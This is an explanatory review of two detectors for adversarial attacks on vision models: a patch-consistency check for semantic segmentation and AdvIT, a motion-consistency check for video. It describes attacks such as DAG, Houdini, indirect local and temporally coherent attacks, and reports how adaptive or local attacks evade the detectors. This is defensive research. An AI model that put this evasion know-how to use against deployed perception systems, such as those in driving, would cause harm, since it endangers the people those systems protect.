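# Mingyan Liu's work on detecting adversarial examples through spatial and temporal consistency

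## What problem were the two detectors meant to solve?

Mingyan Liu, a professor at the University of Michigan, is a co-author of two computer vision methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately and slightly altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) ran a model on overlapping patches of an image and flagged the image when the same pixels got different labels in different patches. In *AdvIT*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019) compared a model's output on a video frame with its output on a copy of that frame rebuilt from earlier frames.

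Chaowei Xiao, then a doctoral student at Michigan, is the first author of both papers. Liu is fifth of six authors on the 2018 paper and eighth of nine on AdvIT. She also chaired the committee for Xiao's dissertation, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, which Xiao defended in June 2020. Ruizhi Deng of Simon Fraser University, Bo Li of the University of Illinois and Dawn Song of Berkeley worked on both detectors. AdvIT also has three authors from IBM Research, where Xiao was working at the time, according to the AdvIT supplement. The author lists don't show who had which idea, so the claims in these papers belong to the teams and not to Liu in particular.

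Xiao, Li, Liu and Song had also developed attacks together. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), they and two co-authors trained one neural network to produce perturbations against another. Once trained, the first network can generate each new attack quickly. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that slightly distorts an image's geometry instead of directly altering its pixel values.

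### Attacks on a single label and on a whole map

The simplest case is a classifier, a model that assigns one label to an entire image. The attacker starts with a photograph x that the model labels correctly and looks for an image x′ that is close to x but gets a different label. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label in advance. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list three common measures of closeness: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance between the images (written L2), and the largest change to any one pixel. When the distance is small, a person will probably see no difference.

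Attackers can usually find such an image without trial and error. Anyone who has a neural network's parameters can compute its gradient, which is a measure of how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower each label's score. The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that makes a wrong label more likely, recomputes the gradient and repeats the process.

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class label such as road, car or person, so the output is a map as large as the image. Xiao and colleagues trained their segmentation models on crops of 512 by 512 pixels, each of which has 262,144 labels. An attacker who wants to replace the whole map must change nearly all of the labels by altering a single image. The network computes each label from a wide area around its pixel, so a change made to flip one label also shifts the scores of its neighbours,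 including those the attacker has already flipped.

This makes the attack harder to set up but does not prevent it. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph of a dog whose segmentation turns into patches of "train" and "person", although no colour value has changed by as much as 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Xiao and colleagues made models output a map in the shape of Hello Kitty for ordinary street photographs. They also used a real driving scene without any cars as a target, which shows the danger more clearly because a vehicle relying on such a map would detect no other cars.

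### How researchers score a segmentation map

The usual score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, one counts the pixels that both of two maps assign to it and divides by the pixels that either map assigns to it; mIoU is the average over classes. Suppose one map marks 100 pixels as car, another marks 80, and 60 of these coincide. The union is 120 pixels and the score for "car" is 0.5. When one of the maps is the correct answer, the same ratio takes the form

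IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels that the model rightly gives to the class, FP those it wrongly gives to it, and FN those it misses. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, point out that the plain share of correct pixels looks too good when a few classes fill most of the picture. mIoU gives a small class as much weight as a large one.

The patch-based detector uses mIoU for a second purpose, to compare two outputs of the same model. This comparison does not require a correct answer, so the detector can run on unlabelled images.

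### DAG and Houdini

Most tests of the two detectors used two attacks. One was Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), by Xie and colleagues, which treats every pixel as a separate target. The attacker first assigns each pixel a wrong label. At each step, the algorithm finds the pixels the model still labels correctly. For these pixels, it adds up the gradients that raise the score of the wrong label and lower the score of the true one. It scales this sum so that no value in the image changes by more than 0.5, adds it to the image and repeats. It stops when no correctly labelled pixels are left, or after 200 steps.

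On a test set of 736 images, DAG cut the mIoU of one standard segmentation network from 65.49% to 4.09%. When Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the perturbations and added them to the same images, the score was 65.47%. The damage therefore comes from the precise arrangement of the perturbations.

For their own tests, Xiao and colleagues wrote a slightly different version of the attack, which at each step works on every pixel that does not yet have its target label. The original stops working on a pixel once its label is wrong in any way. The change suits an attacker who wants the output to show a particular scene, such as the street without cars.

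Houdini starts from a mismatch between how people train segmentation models and how they judge them. Training uses a smooth loss computed pixel by pixel. The final judgement uses mIoU, which depends on counts of labels, and a tiny change in the image usually leaves every count where it was. mIoU therefore offers no useful gradient to follow. Cisse and colleagues replaced it with a surrogate loss, a stand-in that does have one:

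Houdini loss = P(score of the true output − score of the predicted output < γ) × task loss.

Here γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and the task loss is the measure used to evaluate the task, in this case one based on mIoU. The probability varies smoothly with the model's scores and supplies the gradient, which the task loss weights by the size of the error. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the surrogate never exceeds the task loss, and it approaches the task loss as the model's score for the wrong output rises further above its score for the correct one. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true map with the desired one.

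Using the Houdini loss, Cisse and colleagues halved a model's mIoU on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, with a perturbation about 30% less noticeable than the ordinary training loss produced (0.0026 against 0.0037 on their measure of average pixel change). This advantage disappeared when they ran targeted attacks to the end, where the two losses needed almost the same amount of change (0.0392 for Houdini and 0.0389 for the training loss).

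### Resisting an attack and detecting it

A defender can try to make the model give the right output even on an attacked image. The best-known way is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Xiao and colleagues considered this hard to adapt to segmentation, and wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet studied any defence or detector for segmentation models.

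Detection is less demanding than resistance because the model may still fail on the attacked image, as long as a separate check detects and rejects the input. Carlini and Wagner describe the field as turning to detection because most attempts at resistance had not worked. But a car still has to steer after its software rejects a camera frame, and a detector does not recover the correct map.

A detector usually produces a score, and the defender sets a threshold beyond which the system flags an input as attacked. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, and the true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags. A stricter threshold raises both. Even a small false positive rate can matter a great deal in video. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% would mean about 18 false alarms a minute.

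Both detector papers report much of their evidence as AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the detector scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. An AUC of 100% means that some threshold perfectly separates the attacked and clean inputs in the test, but the defender may not pick that threshold beforehand, and it may not work on other images. Carlini and Wagner asked for a more concrete measure, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

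### What the attacker knows

An attacker's strength depends partly on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker, who lacks them, often attacks a substitute model, hoping the same image will also fool the real one.

Attacks also differ in whether they account for the detector. An oblivious attack targets only the model, while an adaptive attack tries to get past both the model and the detector. An attacker with complete access to the model can still be oblivious, and many detectors look excellent against such an attacker.

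Carlini and Wagner showed that such a result can mean little. They defeated all ten of the image-classification detectors they tested, which came from seven papers. Six did significantly worse than people had believed, even against a strong attack that ignored the detector. One detector, which used the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that still ignored it, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. The detector failed completely when they designed the attack to evade it.

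Carlini and Wagner's method was to write a single loss function that is low when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector, and to minimise it by gradient descent. The attack's success depended on the choice of function. One of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off and flagged an image if the outputs varied. It still caught 60% of the images from the first adaptive attack on it. They traced the attack's poor result to a loss function that gradient descent minimised badly. When they instead attacked many randomised copies of the network together, they succeeded 98% of the time.

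Of the ten detectors, the one that randomly switches off parts of the model is the most similar to the work of Xiao, Liu and their co-authors, since it also compares several outputs of one model and relies on randomness. For a time it seemed to withstand an attacker who knew how it worked, but only because the attack was weak. After 2017, then, new detectors needed testing against a strong attack by someone who knew how they worked. Xiao and colleagues cite this advice and gave their adaptive attacker full access to the model and the detection method.

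### The hypothesis

Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property set adversarial examples apart from ordinary images. They had worked with classifiers of small images, either handwritten digits or colour pictures 32 pixels on a side. Xiao and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial examples for other tasks might have properties of their own that a defender could use.

Segmentation was well suited to a consistency check because the label of each pixel depends on what surrounds it. A real car is still a car when the edge of the picture moves a little. A false label exists only because an attacker finely tuned a pattern using the whole image as context. According to Xiao and colleagues, it was unknown in 2018 whether changing that context would remove the false label. Classifiers were less suited to such a check because they return one label for the whole image, which leaves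 no overlapping regions of output to compare.

Video adds a similar constraint in time. Neighbouring frames show mostly the same things in slightly different places, so a model's outputs on them should agree after accounting for motion. Xiao and colleagues applied this idea to segmentation, object detection, human pose estimation and action recognition.

The hypothesis is that known attacks leave traces, which does not imply that every attack must. DAG and Houdini in their original form do not optimize for labels that agree across patches or frames, so it would not be very surprising if they failed to produce such labels. An attacker who knows about the check can add that agreement to the loss function, and the case for either detector depends on how hard the agreement is to achieve.

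## How does the patch check expose an attacked segmentation, and how reliably?

Before building a detector, Xiao and colleagues measured how far a pixel's label depends on the part of the image around it. They took a pixel m, drew K random patches that all contained it, and ran the segmentation model on each patch separately. Each run gives the pixel one label. They then computed the pixel's entropy, which measures how evenly the K labels are spread over the classes:

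H(m) = −Σⱼ Vₘ[j] log Vₘ[j],

where Vₘ[j] is the share of runs in which the pixel received label j. Suppose K is 10. A pixel that comes out as "road" every time has an entropy of 0. An even split between "road" and "sidewalk" gives log 2, or about 0.69, and ten different labels would give log 10, or about 2.30. The formula counts only the winning label in each patch, so a run in which "road" barely wins has the same weight as one in which the model is almost certain.

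On clean street photographs, the high values lie along the outlines of objects, because a slightly different view can move the predicted boundary between a car and the road, for example, by a few pixels. Inside the car or the road, nearby pixels usually determine the label whichever patch the model sees. On attacked images, the high values are more widespread. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the cropping, which weakens the perturbation. A pixel's false label may depend on changes to many other pixels, some of them far away, and a patch contains only some of those changes.

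Later detectors use entropy more directly. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes a simple classifier that separates clean from attacked images by the entropy of the model's output, without patches. Its average detection accuracy reached 100% for some combinations of network and dataset. The heatmaps in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) show high uncertainty where an attack succeeded. This fits the earlier finding, although the two measures of entropy differ.

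### Comparing two patches at a time

The detector itself does not compute entropy. It compares pairs of patches, as follows:

1. Pick a random square patch, 512 pixels on a side.
2. Shift it right and down by two random distances, each between 32 and 64 pixels, to get a second patch.
3. Run the model on each patch separately and keep the labels for the region where the two overlap.
4. Compute the mIoU between the two sets of labels.
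5. Repeat this for K pairs and average the scores. Flag the image if the average falls below a threshold.

With these settings, the overlap covers 77% to 88% of each patch. The two patches therefore show almost the same scene, so there is little reason for their labels to differ on a clean image.

For two label maps of the same region, the score is

mIoU = (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢᵢ / (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ + Σⱼ nⱼᵢ − nᵢᵢ),

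where nᵢⱼ is the number of pixels with label i in the first patch and label j in the second, and N is the number of classes that appear in both.

For example, the model might label 60 pixels of a 100-pixel overlap as road and 40 as car in the first patch. If 55 of the road pixels and 35 of the car pixels keep their labels in the second patch and the other ten switch, the totals are again 60 and 40. Road then scores 55 / (60 + 60 − 55), or 0.85, car scores 35 / (40 + 40 − 35), or 0.78, and the mIoU is 0.81. If only 20 road pixels and 10 car pixels keep their labels, the second patch has 50 pixels of each class. Road then scores 20 / (60 + 50 − 20), or 0.22, car scores 10 / (40 + 50 − 10), or 0.13, and the mIoU drops to 0.17.

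In one set of real examples, a pair of patches from a clean Cityscapes photograph scored 0.70, while pairs from four attacked versions scored between 0.05 and 0.09. The clean score is well below 1 partly because mIoU gives small classes as much weight as large ones. If a pole four pixels wide shifts sideways by one pixel, its old and new positions share only three of the five pixel columns they cover, so the pole scores 0.6.

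The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, so they don't need examples of any attack. On Cityscapes, Xiao and colleagues used the lowest score from a set of clean images, which makes the threshold depend on a single image. For some BDD100K tests, they chose a threshold that passed at least 95% of clean images, which allows false alarms on up to 5% of them.

Small patches remove more of the context that the attack depends on, but they make the model less accurate on clean images, so Xiao and colleagues avoided them. Choosing the patch size at random between 384 and 512 pixels made little difference to the results.

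The number of pairs matters more, because a single pair may land on a part of the scene that is hard to label consistently. Averaging over more pairs reduces this effect but takes more computation. Fifty pairs require 100 runs of the model, and their patches contain about 12.5 times as many pixels as one full 2048 by 1024 Cityscapes photograph, compared with 1.25 times as many for five pairs.

### Results against oblivious attacks

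Xiao and colleagues tested the check on Cityscapes and on BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. They attacked two segmentation networks, a dilated residual network (DRN) with 16.4 million parameters and a deep layer aggregation network (DLA) with 18.1 million. All the attacks used versions of DAG or Houdini to try to make the networks output a particular false map.

On Cityscapes, the main attack targets were Hello Kitty and a "pure" map with one label everywhere. On BDD100K, they were Hello Kitty and the real street scene without cars. Further tests used three more maps: one that spelled out "ECCV 2018", one made of 19 strips with a different class label each, and one that shifted every correct label to another class by a fixed offset.

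The table gives the AUC of the patch check for the main targets, with the range over the two attacks and two targets in each row. The last column shows results for a rival method that compares the model's output on the image with its output on a blurred copy.

| Dataset and model | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 50 | Blur (standard deviation 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, DRN | 91–94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
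| Cityscapes, DLA | 96–98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BDD100K, DRN | 98–100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BDD100K, DLA | 95–99% | 98–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% | 100% |

A single pair of patches separates most attacked images from clean ones, and five pairs work nearly as well as fifty. Results were similar for the three additional targets, with AUCs of 91% to 99% for one pair and at least 99% for five.

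The detector also works with a model that is often wrong, because making the same mistakes in both patches doesn't reduce the agreement between their predictions. On clean BDD100K images, the DLA network had an mIoU of only 46.3% against the correct labels, yet the AUC with five pairs of patches was at least 98%.

Against these attacks, the patch check has no advantage over blurring. With a standard deviation of 3, the blur method reached 100% in all of these tests, and it needs only one extra run of the model. Weaker blurring, with a standard deviation of 0.5, dropped to 88% in one BDD100K test. The reason to prefer patches is adaptive attacks, which Xiao and colleagues found much more damaging to the blur method.

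Every target in these tests replaced the entire segmentation map. Even the natural-looking target, a street without cars, was a different street from the one in the photograph, so the attacker had to change labels almost everywhere. This gives a consistency check many places to find a disagreement.

### Transfer between segmentation models

Xiao and colleagues also examined whether an image that fools one segmentation model fools another, as many black-box attacks require. They trained three copies of the same DRN architecture from different random starting points and attacked each one with Hello Kitty as the target. Each attack gave at least 96% of the pixels the target label on the model it was made for, but mostly failed on the other two. Tests with other architectures and on BDD100K gave similar results.

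They measured success on the other copies by comparing the output with the target map, leaving out pixels where the target matched the correct label. They also dropped the 13 lowest-scoring of the 19 classes on Cityscapes, because the models segment some classes badly anyway. Dropping them can only raise the average, so it does not explain the poor transfer.

As a control, Xiao and colleagues trained image classifiers with the same architectures on MNIST and CIFAR10, two collections of small images. Targeted attacks on these classifiers transferred well between copies. They concluded that segmentation itself, not the architectures, caused the poor transfer. The control supports this only in part, because it also used different images and a different attack, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. They suggested that a perturbation may concentrate on certain regions and that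 different models may use the context around those regions differently, but they left the actual cause to future work.

Other researchers have since found ways to improve transfer. *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (2021) attributes the earlier difficulty to the way segmentation networks recognise objects at several scales, and presents an attack that transfers well. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) still say that most existing attacks transfer poorly. They give reasons close to the 2018 guess: models use the context around an object to correct a false label, and different models focus on different parts of the image.

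Song and colleagues address this by computing the perturbation on copies of the image in which only random rectangles remain visible. This raised the transfer success rate by an average of 8.55% compared with the best earlier attacks. A perturbation that works when much of the image is missing might also survive cropping better than those from DAG or Houdini. But the defences they tested were adversarial training, pruning and added noise, so their results don't show whether it does.

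### Retests on other networks and other attacks

Lis and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, compared the patch check with their own detector, which feeds the model's label map to a second network that generates a matching street image. The generated image resembles the input if the labels are right, but looks very different if an attacker has replaced the map. They developed the method mainly to find unexpected objects on the road, such as animals or lost tyres.

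Lis and colleagues tested two other segmentation networks, Bayesian SegNet and PSPNet, on 500 Cityscapes images and 1,000 from BDD100K. They used the DAG and Houdini attacks, with a pure map and a map of shifted labels as targets. They compared the patch check, using fifty pairs of patches, with image resynthesis, which requires only one pass through each of its two networks. Over the 16 combinations of network, dataset, attack and target, both methods had AUCs between 90% and 100%, averaging 97.9% for the patch check and 98.2% for resynthesis. Resynthesis did better on Cityscapes and the patch check slightly better on BDD100K, where the resynthesis generator was at a disadvantage because it had been trained on Cityscapes. The patch check thus worked on models that its developers had not tried, but against the same two attacks and with targets that again replaced the whole map.

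*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) introduced a different attack, which alters pixels in one part of an image to change the labels in another. For example, an attacker might put a sticker on a building to make a nearby car disappear from the segmentation map. The loss function has one term to push the targeted pixels towards a false label and another to keep all the other labels unchanged. In most of the paper's experiments, more than 98% of the other pixels kept their labels.

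Networks that use a lot of context are especially vulnerable. Context makes them more accurate on clean images, but it also lets a perturbation change the labels of distant pixels. In one experiment, the attack could alter only 5% of the background area, yet it gave the intended false label to 44% of the targeted pixels on PSANet, which links distant parts of an image. The figure was only 1% on FCN, an older network that uses less context.

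Nakka and Salzmann then ran three detectors on attacked Cityscapes images: the patch check with fifty pairs, image resynthesis, and their own detector, which measures how far the network's internal features lie from those typical of each class. The table gives the range of AUCs over four networks.

| Pixels altered | Labels attacked | Patch check | Image resynthesis | Nakka and Salzmann's detector |
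|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Whole map | 89–100% | 100% | 94–100% |
| One rectangle, 2.3% of the image | Whole map | 65–71% | 63–100% | 92–100% |
| All of the background | Vehicles and people | 57–61% | 69–76% | 90–100% |
| Small parts of the background | Vehicles and people | 50–59% | 65–82% | 87–100% |

The patch check did well only when the attack altered the whole image and replaced the whole map. In the last row, it did about as well as guessing. None of these attacks took the patch check into account, so an attacker can get past it without knowing it exists.

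Nakka and Salzmann suggest that patches agree about as much under a local attack as they do on a clean image. When the attack removes a few cars, for example, most of the map is still correct and stable. In the third row, the attack changed pixels all over the background, yet the AUC was at most 61%, which shows that the fooled area can matter more than the altered area.

The patch check can also perform poorly when an attack changes many labels. On PSANet, the attack with a single rectangle changed 60% of all labels, but the patch check's AUC was only 65%, while resynthesis reached 100%. The rectangle carried a "universal" perturbation, computed once to work on any image, so its effect should depend little on the exact context of one photograph. Many patches also contain no part of the rectangle, and the model labels those as it would on a clean image.

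Larger perturbations are easier to catch. Nakka and Salzmann attacked PSPNet by altering the background, using several step sizes. In two of these attacks, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.01 and 0.20, on a scale of 0 to 1. The patch check's AUC was 48% for the attack with the smaller change and 88% for the other. The share of wrong labels was 14% in both, so the smaller change was just as effective and much harder to detect.

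Nakka and Salzmann did not replicate the original test exactly. They used patches 256 pixels on a side instead of 512, although Xiao and colleagues had warned against small patches. But Nakka and Salzmann had also reduced the photographs to 1024 by 512 pixels, so each patch covered the same share of the scene as a 512-pixel patch at full size. A 512-pixel patch would have filled the height of the reduced image and left no room for the vertical shift. Some of their figures also vary. For the rectangle attack on FCN, the patch check gets 71% in the main results and 82% in the supplement. Their own detector was trained on attacked images, which the patch check does not use. The two retests are also not fully independent, because Nakka and Salzmann co-wrote the resynthesis paper. These problems might explain a few percentage points, but hardly a fall from around 90% to nearly 50% on the same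 networks with the same patches.

A more recent approach checks whether two models that perform different tasks agree. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector, which finds and names objects, with an instance segmentation model, which also outlines each one. An object counts as consistent if both models find it in the same place and give it the same label. Clean images had much higher consistency scores than attacked ones. This comparison could in principle expose a single missing car, unless the perturbation removes it from both outputs.

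## How does AdvIT use motion to find attacked video frames?

In AdvIT, Xiao and colleagues correct for motion before comparing a model's outputs on neighbouring video frames. If a car moves 12 pixels to the right between frames, its labels should move too, and a detector that ignored this would flag ordinary traffic as suspicious.

They take the current frame Xₜ, which an attacker may have altered, and an earlier frame Xₜ₋ᵢ. A neural network called FlowNet estimates the optical flow, which is how far each pixel has moved between the two frames. AdvIT adds random noise to these distances, to make things harder for an attacker who knows the method. It then shifts, or "warps", the pixels of the earlier frame by the resulting distances. This produces a pseudo frame, an estimate of the current frame made out of old pixels:

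pseudo frame = warp(R(Xₜ₋ᵢ, Xₜ) + α, Xₜ₋ᵢ),

where R is the flow estimator and α is the noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.

The model then processes both the current frame and the pseudo frame, and AdvIT scores how well the two outputs agree. If they agree poorly, AdvIT flags the current frame as attacked. It can repeat this for each of the k previous frames, which gives it k comparisons. Like the patch check, AdvIT doesn't require correct labels or retraining the model.

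### Why the perturbation does not carry over

The pseudo frame takes all its colours from the earlier frame and uses the current frame only to estimate motion. If the earlier frame is clean, the pseudo frame contains no perturbation, and the model labels it roughly as it would label the real scene. The same model gives the attacker's chosen output on the attacked current frame.

A perturbation could still have an indirect effect by distorting the flow. In *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2022) found that attacks on an action recognition model badly distorted its flow estimates, although the attacker was only trying to change the final label. But their classifier took the flow as its input, so the attack had to change the flow to change the label. An attack on a segmentation model doesn't need to disturb a separate flow network. If it did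 so accidentally, the pseudo frame would be a worse copy of the scene, and the outputs would probably disagree even more.

An attacker may also alter every frame, in which case the pseudo frame contains the earlier frame's perturbation, shifted along the flow. Xiao and colleagues tested this by attacking each frame independently. Two of their segmentation targets, a map of 19 stripes and a map with the text "ICCV 2019", were the same in every frame. If the earlier perturbation had still worked after the warp, the model would have produced the same false map for both the pseudo frame and the real one, and AdvIT would have missed the attack. AdvIT's AUC was 100%, so the warp evidently broke the perturbation. This fits the earlier finding that DAG's perturbations did almost no damage after Xie and colleagues shuffled them.

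### How AdvIT scores agreement

The score depends on the task. For segmentation it is mIoU, as in the patch check.

An object detector outputs rectangular boxes, each with a class label. AdvIT takes each box from the pseudo frame and finds the box in the current frame that overlaps it most, measured by intersection over union. The score is the average of these overlaps and does not depend on the class labels.

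Suppose the model finds one car in the pseudo frame, in a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the current frame has a box of the same size 10 pixels farther right. The boxes share 4,500 of the 5,500 pixels they cover together, so the score is 0.82. If an attack removes the car from the current frame's output, the score drops to 0. But if the attack changes only the label, from "car" to "person", the score stays at 0.82. It also stays the same if the attack adds a false object elsewhere, because the average covers only the boxes from the pseudo frame.

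These two weaknesses are inferences from the algorithm, and none of the AdvIT results test them directly. AdvIT caught nearly all the DAG attacks on object detectors, so those attacks must have moved or removed boxes. Other attacks mostly change the label. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) simulated patches on cars that made an object detector label them as people. When the attack was not designed to evade their defence, a second classifier given only the boxes still recognised nearly all of these objects as cars from their shape and movement. The boxes around such an object would probably overlap normally between frames.

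Action recognition gives one label, such as "playing the flute", to a whole clip. The model that Xiao and colleagues used computes a score for every class at every frame, then averages over the frames. AdvIT rebuilds the clip out of pseudo frames and runs the model on both versions. For N frames and C classes, it converts each version's scores into a list of N × C probabilities that add up to 1. It compares the two lists, P and Q, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in both directions:

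KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q).

This measures how much two lists of probabilities disagree, so identical lists give 0. For example, comparing (0.9, 0.1) with (0.8, 0.2) gives 0.08, and comparing it with (0.1, 0.9) gives 3.5.

### Results against oblivious attacks

Xiao and colleagues report a detection rate above 95% across the four tasks, which also include human pose estimation (locating a person's joints). When they attacked frames independently with DAG or Houdini, the AUC was 100% in every segmentation test, 98% to 100% for pose estimation, and 97% to 100% for object detection. The lowest values came from tests that used one previous frame that was itself under attack, and all of them rose to 100% with five previous frames.

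Stronger perturbations were harder to detect. The table gives the AUC for perturbations limited to 2, 16 and 32 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values.

| Task | Previous frames (k) | Limit 2 | Limit 16 | Limit 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 1, 3 or 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Object detection | 1 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| Object detection | 3 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| Object detection | 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.2% |
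| Pose estimation | 1 | 98.4% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Pose estimation | 5 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Nakka and Salzmann found the opposite for the patch check, which caught larger perturbations more easily. The AdvIT supplement gives no reason for the decline. If the earlier frames were also attacked, a stronger perturbation may have survived the warp more often. Using five previous frames recovers most of the loss for object detection but makes little difference for pose estimation.

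The pseudo frames don't have to be accurate copies. For segmentation, their root-mean-square error was 0.045 with one previous frame and about 0.06 with five, whether or not the earlier frames were attacked. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.045 is about 11 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Xiao and colleagues added more noise to the flow, which raised the error to 0.16, or about 41 steps, and still detected 100% of the attacks on segmentation. These errors are larger than the perturbations in their main tests, which they limited to a size of 8. A model can evidently tolerate a fairly poor copy of a scene because nobody has tuned the copy's errors to change the model's output.

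### A retest with newer attacks

AdvIT did much worse in a test by another team. In *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, Song, Cong and colleagues (2024) tested it with two action recognition models, C3D and I3D, and two collections of short clips, UCF-101 and HMDB-51. They used three attack methods, two of them in both targeted and untargeted versions. AdvIT detected between 9% and 31% of the attacked videos, depending on the attack, model and dataset. It wrongly flagged 3.2% of the clean videos from UCF-101 and 4.1% of those from HMDB-51, so it did better than random flagging.

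Song, Cong and colleagues attribute this to attacks that stay coherent over time. One such attack, StyleFool, first changes the visual style of the whole clip. Another, U3D, adds smooth patterns of artificial noise that work on many videos. Warping a smooth pattern by a few pixels changes it very little, so these perturbations may well survive warping, unlike those from DAG and Houdini.

The retest has some limits. The researchers who ran it were promoting a competing defence, which cleans videos instead of flagging them, and they used a different flow network, SpyNet. They also reported results at only one threshold, and a less strict one would have caught more attacks but raised more false alarms. Still, AdvIT's AUC of nearly 100%, like the patch check's, came from a narrow set of attacks.

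### Speed

Xiao and colleagues describe AdvIT as real-time and give a detection time of 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 0.033 seconds, so only the fastest configurations can check every frame as it arrives. If a check takes 0.4 seconds, twelve more frames arrive before it finishes, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 5.6 metres. The system could check only some frames or run several checks in parallel, but each result would take just as long.

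Song, Cong and colleagues found that processing a video with AdvIT took about 0.43 seconds on a recent graphics card, compared with about 0.01 seconds or less for the classifiers alone. Most of the extra time goes into building several pseudo frames and running the model on them.

### Other defences for video

Thakur and Li (2022), in *PAT*, avoid both of these costs. They subtract the current frame from the average of its two neighbours:

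transition frame = (Xₜ₋₁ + Xₜ₊₁)/2 − Xₜ.

The static background mostly cancels out, which leaves the moving objects and any perturbation that differs from frame to frame. A small neural network then classifies the result as clean or attacked. Thakur and Li trained it on ordinary random noise, so it did not need examples of any attack. The network classified about 83% of frames correctly when trained on transition frames, compared with about 52%, little better than guessing, when trained on the original frames.

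PAT takes 0.01 seconds per video. On an attack that alters only some frames of a clip, the PAT paper reports an AUC of 97.6% for PAT and 97% for AdvIT, a gap too small to rank the two. On an attack that alters every frame, PAT had an AUC of 94.1%.

Detection can be even simpler for action recognition, because the label does not depend on where things are in the picture. Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, classify each frame separately and count the frames whose label differs from those of both neighbours. They flag a video if these make up at least 17.5% of its frames. At this threshold, they caught 88% of attacked videos (recall), and 68% of the videos they flagged had been attacked (precision).

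Those figures are weak. Jia and colleagues describe a test set of 500 clean and 1,000 attacked videos, and flagging every video would have given 67% precision and 100% recall. Some of their other figures can't be right for such a set. At their lowest threshold, 58% precision and 95% recall would mean nearly 700 false alarms from 500 clean videos.

Jia and colleagues also tried to repair attacked videos by rebuilding frames from their neighbours, much as AdvIT builds pseudo frames. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 31% to 64% when the attack had altered only a few frames, but accuracy stayed at 59% when it had altered all of them. AdvIT can still work then because it only checks whether the outputs for the original and rebuilt frames differ, whereas repair succeeds only if the rebuilt frame gives the correct output.

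Zhang and colleagues repair videos in another way. If the estimated flow is right, warping one frame along it should reproduce its neighbour. They make small changes to the input video until the warped frame matches its neighbour as closely as possible, then classify the result. Accuracy on attacked UCF-101 clips rose from 10.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean clips fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. The strongest attack designed with knowledge of the defence reduced accuracy to 25.5% or less.

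The same method also worked on an attack that shifts the colour of each whole frame, raising accuracy from 34% to 79.5%. That attack hardly disturbed the flow, but the colours of neighbouring frames no longer matched, and Zhang and colleagues compare pixels as well as motion.

### Motion checks in driving systems

An attacker on the road is more likely to put a pattern on an object than to edit the camera's output. Man and colleagues argue that AdvIT is vulnerable to such patches because the patches keep the flow consistent from frame to frame. A patch on the back of a van moves with the van, so it also appears in the pseudo frame, and the model may make the same mistake both times. They did not test this on AdvIT. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports that patches caused errors in driving systems built on vision-language models,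 and that these errors lasted six to eight frames in a row on average. Requiring agreement over three to five frames would therefore not have removed them.

PercepGuard, the detector that Man and colleagues developed, instead checks whether a tracked object's label fits its shape, position and movement. A neural network predicts the object's class using only the sequence of boxes around it. If the object detector labels the object a person but the boxes move like a car, the system raises an alarm. This catches label changes that AdvIT would probably miss because its overlap measure ignores class. PercepGuard needs about five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. In tests on BDD100K, it detected at least 99.6% of the patch attacks that weren't designed to evade it, with false alarms on 5% of clean objects.

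PercepGuard did less well in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which built 147 attacked sequences of cars labelled as pedestrians. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.781, against 0.812 to 0.834 for the paper's own defence. The test is small, and the paper notes that such sequences are hard to construct.

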